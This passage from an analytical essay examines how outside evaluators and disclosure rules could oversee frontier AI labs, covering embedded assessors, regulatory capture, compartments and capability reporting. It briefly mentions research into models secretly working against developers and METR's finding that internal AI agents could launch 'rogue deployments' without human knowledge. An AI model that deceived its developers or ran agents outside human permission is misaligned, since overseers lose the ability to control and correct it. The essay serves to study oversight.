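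Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has the widest remit. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking at training, evaluations and internal use. The team will get selected models, including unreleased ones, with some of their training data and monitoring records. METR will examine bad behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which analyzes what happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training.

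The fourth organization, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, has published its terms in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI, and to selected alignment tests. Transluce says this is "not comparable" to employee-level access. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should make unreasonable refusals embarrassing.

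Transluce isn't allowed to publish results about internal-only models. Its full, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, and it can take disputes about access to the same committee. The reporting requirement is the provision most worth copying, because if Transluce noticed something alarming in an unreleased model, a body that can stop a release would hear about it even though the public wouldn't.

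Under its terms, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule guards against publishing gossip, but a remark over lunch may be the first sign of a sealed project. To publish it, the assessor who heard it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it or look for evidence outside her agreed scope. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

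Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what Altman promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable, and notes that OpenAI started them voluntarily. Apollo itself had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers need the same access as employees. It wrote that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

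A narrow scope probably helps the research, because four months on four defined questions should produce better answers than four months of open-ended investigation. But the four scopes together cover only work that OpenAI has chosen to show someone.

### Anthropic's internal readers

Anthropic also uses its own staff as a check. It removes sensitive passages from its public risk reports, but it gave all the text removed from its pilot report to METR, its internal Stress-Testing Team, and technical employees more broadly (Anthropic, 2025). METR and the Stress-Testing Team had to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. For its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic again gave the team and technical employees access to the removed text, and promised it to some outside reviewers.

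Overseers who read both versions of the report can check whether the public one is more reassuring than the private one. But even the complete report contains only what its writers knew, so overseers can't tell from the text whether the writers knew about every model.

Still, wide circulation could expose a hidden project in another way, because a member of a sealed team who reads the full report may notice that her model isn't in it. She can then infer that the risk staff were probably never told about the model, which her compartment would normally keep her from knowing. If a tenth of a lab's employees read the report and the team has ten members, the chance that at least one of them reads it is about 65%, assuming that readers are spread evenly. If every technical employee can read it, at least one member almost certainly will. This works only if the report describes internal models one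 by one, because a member of the team can't tell whether a phrase like "other internal models" includes hers.

| Arrangement | What it covers | How a sealed project could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors can use | Nobody told the risk assessors |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI didn't select it |
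| METR at OpenAI | The largest reinforcement learning run | It was a different run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | It was outside the agreed work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | Transluce didn't know to ask |
| Full risk reports for Anthropic staff | Everything the report's writers included | The writers didn't know of it |

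Of these, METR's role at Anthropic is closest to that of an overseer cleared to see every compartment. METR would fill that role if Anthropic promised that no compartment was closed to it and that the permission system would notify it of each new compartment.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a way to test such a promise. It recommends that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to prove them false. A lab could claim, for instance, that its safety staff have tested every model now in internal use. A single sealed model that the staff hadn't tested would disprove the claim, so evaluators would have a reason to search outside the projects they had been shown.

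### What resident bank examiners missed

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The largest American banks have had government examiners on site for decades. The law lets these examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and makes obstructing them a crime. No AI evaluator has powers like these, so the record of bank examiners shows roughly how well an overseer might do under favorable conditions.

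In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on a portfolio of complex bets on corporate debt. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main regulator, had about 65 examiners there with the right to see everything. A Senate investigation found in 2013 that the bank had told them almost nothing about the portfolio before newspapers wrote about it. The examiners therefore didn't know what to ask for. The investigation also faulted them for not following up on reports they had received, which showed that the bank's traders were repeatedly breaching their risk limits.

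According to the same investigation, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, ordered the bank in 2011 to stop sending the regulator a daily report on its investment bank's profits and losses because he thought it was too much information. The regulator objected, and the reports resumed. An evaluator whose access depended on the company's invitation would have had less power to contest the decision.

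Examiners can also come to see things as the bank does, which is called capture. This rarely involves bribery. Examiners spend their days with likeable, well-informed people, depend on them for explanations, and may hope to work for them one day. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. He found them too deferential to the banks, and one employee told him that within three weeks of starting the job they had seen the capture set in. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed dismissed in 2012 after seven months, said that her managers pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed denied it, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding who was right.

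These cases show that examiners can fail even when they work on site and have a legal right to every file. They can't show how often examiners fail, because they are all well-known failures, and examination reports are confidential, so the public seldom hears when an examiner prevents a loss.

### Capture at AI labs

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that it works from a research center that also hosts some employees of AI companies, and that some of its staff have strong social ties to such employees. Friendships like these might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

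Gyges is right about authority and about the ties, but the claim that embedding METR looks like an attempt to evade oversight goes too far. METR's only payment from Anthropic for the work was free use of Anthropic's models. METR also said publicly that those models might already have crossed a warning threshold, which a captured evaluator would probably have kept to itself. A harder test of METR's independence would be a finding that Anthropic badly wanted to keep quiet.

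Money could matter more at OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work. OpenAI's rules for assessors include cooling-off periods and conflict-of-interest disclosures. The company must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts. Screening is reasonable for people who will handle secrets, but a lab could use it to keep out an awkward investigator. It would be harder to abuse if the company had to explain every rejection to the directors' committee.

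Bank regulators rotate examiners among banks every few years to limit regulatory capture. A lab's overseers could rotate too, but a newcomer might need months to understand the research, and few specialists can do the job.

### Too much to read, and a list that management keeps

METR's assessment of research speed took about 1,100 hours, assuming two and a half people worked 40-hour weeks for eleven weeks. Six full-time overseers work about 11,500 hours a year, enough for ten investigations of that size. At a lab with 100 compartments, they would therefore check most compartments lightly or not at all.

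Choosing some compartments at random would help, because managers couldn't predict which ones the overseers would skip. If the overseers visited a random tenth of the compartments each month, each one would have about a 28% chance of going a year without a visit. The overseers could spend the rest of their time on the projects with the strongest models.

Random visits work only for compartments on the list, which management keeps. Automatic notices help if software sends them whenever anyone creates a restricted folder or repository, and if the people who run that software can't switch them off unnoticed. The overseers would also need a check that doesn't depend on the list, such as accounting for all of the lab's chip time. And they would need a way for any employee to ask whether a codename is registered, which they could answer yes or no without saying what it stands for.

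### One more person worth hacking

Anyone who can open every compartment is a target. In the invented lab, one in ten successful attacks hit one of the five exempt executives, and the average successful attack exposed 19% of the lab's secrets. Adding three overseers with the same access would raise that average to about 24%, if each were successfully attacked as often as each executive.

METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later attackers, possibly the same ones, systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive. Still, a nonprofit will find it hard to defend itself as well as a company with billions in revenue, so it makes sense to keep the secrets on the lab's premises and machines, as is done for Transluce's staff at OpenAI.

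If an overseer uses a company laptop, however, the lab's security staff can see what she searches for, and an executive who learned that she had been reading the storage logs for a particular building would know what she suspected. The lab needs records of her searches in case she is a spy, but it could let the directors' committee decide who reads them. She could also open one compartment at a time, with access that expires when the check is over.

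### Whether two or three overseers do better than one

Overseers with different employers are harder to capture together, and each has a reason to be careful if another may check the same project. Banking offers some evidence that the employer matters. State and federal officials take turns examining many American state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so neither side picks the easier cases. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners downgraded banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. A lab watched only by the more lenient kind of overseer could not show that it deserved its good ratings.

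OpenAI has four assessors with different employers, but their scopes differ, so they can do little to check one another. METR works at both OpenAI and Anthropic. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it examined the strongest internal models that several companies chose to share. An evaluator who has seen several labs can recognize when one is doing something odd. But if METR became captured or overstretched, more than one lab would lose its best outside check at once.

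A rough calculation shows how much extra overseers can help. Suppose a dangerous project is missing from the list 20% of the time, in which case every overseer misses it. If it is on the list, each overseer has a 30% chance of overlooking or excusing it, independently of the others. One overseer would then miss 44% of such projects, two would miss 27%, and three would miss 22%. These figures overstate the benefit of adding overseers, because real overseers talk to one another and may each assume that somebody else has looked.

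A second overseer helps a good deal and a third much less, while each adds another target for spies. Improving the list of projects would help more than hiring a third overseer. Two overseers would miss about 14% of dangerous projects if only 5% were missing from the list.

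## Whether capabilities can be disclosed while methods stay secret

Inventories and overseers let a few more people see into sealed projects. Another proposal would inform far more people, but only about what a lab's strongest internal models can do. The lab would keep its model weights and training methods in compartments.

### What the proposals ask for

*4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (TIME, 2024) proposes that a lab tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan, without disclosing how it achieved it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the article. They disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, but both supported this measure and three others. A lab would also publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow, and a safety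 case, which is its argument that a model won't cause a catastrophe. Regulators wouldn't have to approve the safety case, but outside scientists could look for mistakes in it. Whistleblower protections based on those in the vetoed bill would cover staff who reported extreme risks or broken laws.

Ball and Kokotajlo suggested that the government's AI Safety Institute could announce a new capability without naming the lab. If there were five frontier labs, a rival that knew it wasn't responsible could guess the right one a quarter of the time. The public wouldn't know which company to question.

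Kokotajlo's April 2025 proposal, published by the AI Futures Project, goes further. Once a company's models reached an agreed score, the company would post its best internal results on every capability of interest. It would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers heavily monitored access to every model it still used internally, to look for dangerous behavior. The company would keep its safety case up to date and invite public comment, and employees could criticize the safety case online without asking permission. Kokotajlo wants companies to promise all this and governments to require it. He expects the proposal to put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models and safety cases, which is plausible if the alternative is a few dozen people inside the company.

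Forethought also wants labs to disclose who is using their AI, for what, and with how much computing power. This could expose 1,500 AI agents working secretly for an executive, which a list of test scores would not. If information is too dangerous to publish, Forethought would still have the lab share it with many of its employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies. Independent auditors would check that the information was accurate and the redactions justified.

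Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes a more modest rule, under which large developers would publish a summary of their safety tests when they deploy a model. A model meant only for internal use might never trigger this requirement. Delaney and colleagues would instead require a risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable model internally.

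### What a rival learns from a score

Competitors also learn from a published score. Suppose a rival has five ideas for making its models better at mathematics, only one of which works, and needs two months to test each. Finding the right one will take six months on average. If the rival learns only that another lab has succeeded, the search still takes six months on average, but the rival has more reason to start it and keep going. If it also learns which idea worked, it needs two months.

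Disclosure can help rivals in other ways. Investors are more willing to fund something that another company has already done. Researchers with access to a model could distill it by training another model on its answers. An employee who explains in public why a model worries her may reveal how it works.

How much a lab loses by disclosing a capability depends on how far ahead it is. Suppose it uses a model internally for six months before release, and a rival needs four months to match the model after hearing of it. The rival catches up in month ten if the lab says nothing until release, but in month four, before the model is on sale, if the lab discloses the capability on the first day. If the rival would have matched the model on its own in month five, though, disclosure shortens the lab's lead by only one month.

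Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would start an intense race. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government will find out about a secret AGI project through spying. He thinks publishing capabilities and safety cases would mostly give China information it already had or couldn't use to go faster. He also says company leaders and government officials tend to exaggerate the downside of publishing.

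This reply is good when applied to a state with a capable intelligence service. It is weaker when applied to an American competitor, which would risk prosecution if it spied as states do, or to small developers and criminals. But competitors have other sources. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post, quotes a former OpenAI employee as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". The post also describes a March 2025 agreement in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft committed to share information about certain threats and capability advances, although it isn't clear how binding this is. If a lab's main rivals already hear about its new capabilities from friends or through an industry body, the lab gains little by hiding them from the public.

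### How DeepSeek followed o1

The best-known test of these arguments began in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning and showed users a summary. Willison writes in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that one of OpenAI's reasons was competitive advantage, which he took to mean stopping other companies from training their models on o1's reasoning.

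OpenAI did, however, reveal roughly how o1 worked. *Test-time compute*, an online guide, notes that the company acknowledged using large-scale reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning but did not disclose the algorithm, the model's size or the amount of computation. The results also let readers see that using more computation on each answer improved o1's scores. On a mathematics competition for school students, it scored 74% with one attempt per question, 83% when it took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000.

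About two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model, R1. It performed about as well as o1's preview on several mathematics and problem-solving tests and showed its reasoning to users, according to *Reasoning Revealed*. The full R1 followed in January 2025. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that DeepSeek let anyone use the weights and train other models on R1's answers, and that it published a paper on how it trained the model.

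OpenAI's secrecy about the details therefore protected its lead for only a few months. But the case is weak evidence against disclosing capabilities alone, because OpenAI also described its general method and sold access to the model. DeepSeek may also have started before the announcement, since researchers had already published papers on this kind of training and two months is a short time to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of distillation. If that is true, DeepSeek benefited from access to OpenAI's models. That would be a reason to worry about Kokotajlo's 10,000 researchers, but not about a published score.

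Synthesis AI's company blog mentions plenty of other attempts to replicate o1, and describes DeepSeek's R1 as a replication that confirmed and openly published many of the ideas behind such models. But DeepSeek didn't share the reasoning examples it used to start the training, and the AI company Hugging Face launched a project to fill the gap (McCormick, 2025). A lab can thus reveal far more than a score and still leave competitors with work to do.

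### OpenAI's loss figures

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, including one it hadn't released. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), conceded in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but argued that the industry's need for shared safety measures mattered more.

The same day, Raschka (2026) welcomed the figures in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* as evidence that pre-training was still improving. Such evidence helps a rival decide where to spend its money. A mathematics score would have revealed less, because it doesn't show which stage of training produced the improvement.

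The public also learned a good deal. Within two days, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that the loss had been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, another reader, Davidmanheim (2026), points out a problem with Pachocki's plan to base common limits for AI developers partly on this measure. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 70. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54, and the second model looks better. A limit would have to correct for this, for example by measuring loss per character.

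Kaplan described the loss chart that Anthropic published on December 4 as a response in kind. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked OpenAI for sharing its figures "at a real cost to itself". It is too early to tell whether those figures helped a competitor catch up.

### Who should be told

A lab can tell some people about a capability without telling everyone. The table estimates the chance that the news leaks, depending on which group the lab tells. As before, it assumes that each person has a 1% chance a year of revealing the secret.

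| Who is told | Chance of a leak within six months | What they add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A board of 10 | 5% | Power to overrule or dismiss the chief executive | Few directors can judge a test result |
| 20 officials at a regulator | 10% | Comparison with other labs, and penalties | They can act only if the law lets them |
| All 2,000 staff | Over 99% | Knowledge of how the tests work | The company can fire them |
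| 10,000 outside researchers | Over 99% | Tests of their own | Some may work for a rival |
| Everyone | 100% | Many more experts, and pressure from voters | Criminals hear too |

Telling the board adds so little risk of a leak that the risk is a poor reason not to tell them. Telling all the staff may give away nearly as much as publishing, because rivals will probably find out either way, while the public gets only rumors that the company can deny. A lab willing to tell its whole staff a general score therefore has little reason not to publish it. This argument depends on the assumed 1% chance of a leak per person. With Grimes's estimate from the FBI scandal, the chance that one of 2,000 employees reveals the secret within six months is only about 22%.

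The groups also differ in what a lab can safely tell them. Anthropic lets its technical employees read passages that it removes from its public risk reports, and California's regulator receives summaries that the public can't see. Both arrangements work only for information that won't be made public.

In early 2026, METR tried an approach between telling only a regulator and telling everyone. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, which OpenAI had hidden from o1's users. METR published its main conclusion, that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but couldn't make them very hard to stop. In return for access, METR let the companies redact information about themselves. A company could also withdraw without anyone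 announcing it, until it had approved any of its non-public information for the report. METR admits leaving out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

Working in a small circle also made METR's analysis harder. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR researcher writes that the team had to tie every question to a specific risk and couldn't make open-ended requests, such as asking a company to describe its training process in detail. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss everything the companies had shared. Once more people could join the discussion, they raised many new considerations. The researcher would like AI companies to publish nearly all their research, but accepts that this would destroy enormously valuable intellectual property and give up much of America's lead over China.

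### Dangerous abilities

A lab can announce that a model is good at hacking without saying what it can hack. Suppose a model finds serious flaws in a widely used operating system. If the lab names the system before its maker has fixed them, attackers will know where to look. The lab could instead announce that the model has passed its danger threshold for hacking and tell only the maker about the flaws. Forethought proposes letting people who protect critical systems use such a model before anyone else, and having several parties watch them, because someone hired to fix a flaw might secretly exploit it.

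When a lab tests whether a model can help make biological weapons, most of the danger is in the details of the tests. The questions and the model's answers might help someone make a virus, but a score above a threshold wouldn't. The lab could publish the score and leave out the organism and the steps the model helped with.

Thieves can use even a bare capability score to choose which model to steal. A lab could therefore give the score to its board and regulator at once and to the public a little later, after it has secured the weights. The delay would need a fixed limit, because a lab can always say that its security isn't good enough yet.

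### When the result gives away the method

Capabilities are hardest to separate from methods when the question is how fast a lab's research is speeding up. For its assessment of Anthropic, METR received figures on each stage of training, the computing power used for each kind of task, and forecasts for a future model, according to the summary Mowshowitz quotes. If a lab disclosed that it had moved half of its training to programming problems and that its models had improved twice as fast since, it would provide evidence about acceleration but also show every other lab how to train a model.

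Anthropic's reason for the redactions in METR's assessment is that the evidence could help other developers. That is believable for figures like these, but readers can't check whether it holds for any particular redaction.

Mowshowitz thinks Congress should see the full report and supports a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would give the evidence to people who can change the law, but they would need help interpreting it. A member who read out a training figure at a public hearing would also reveal it to Anthropic's competitors.
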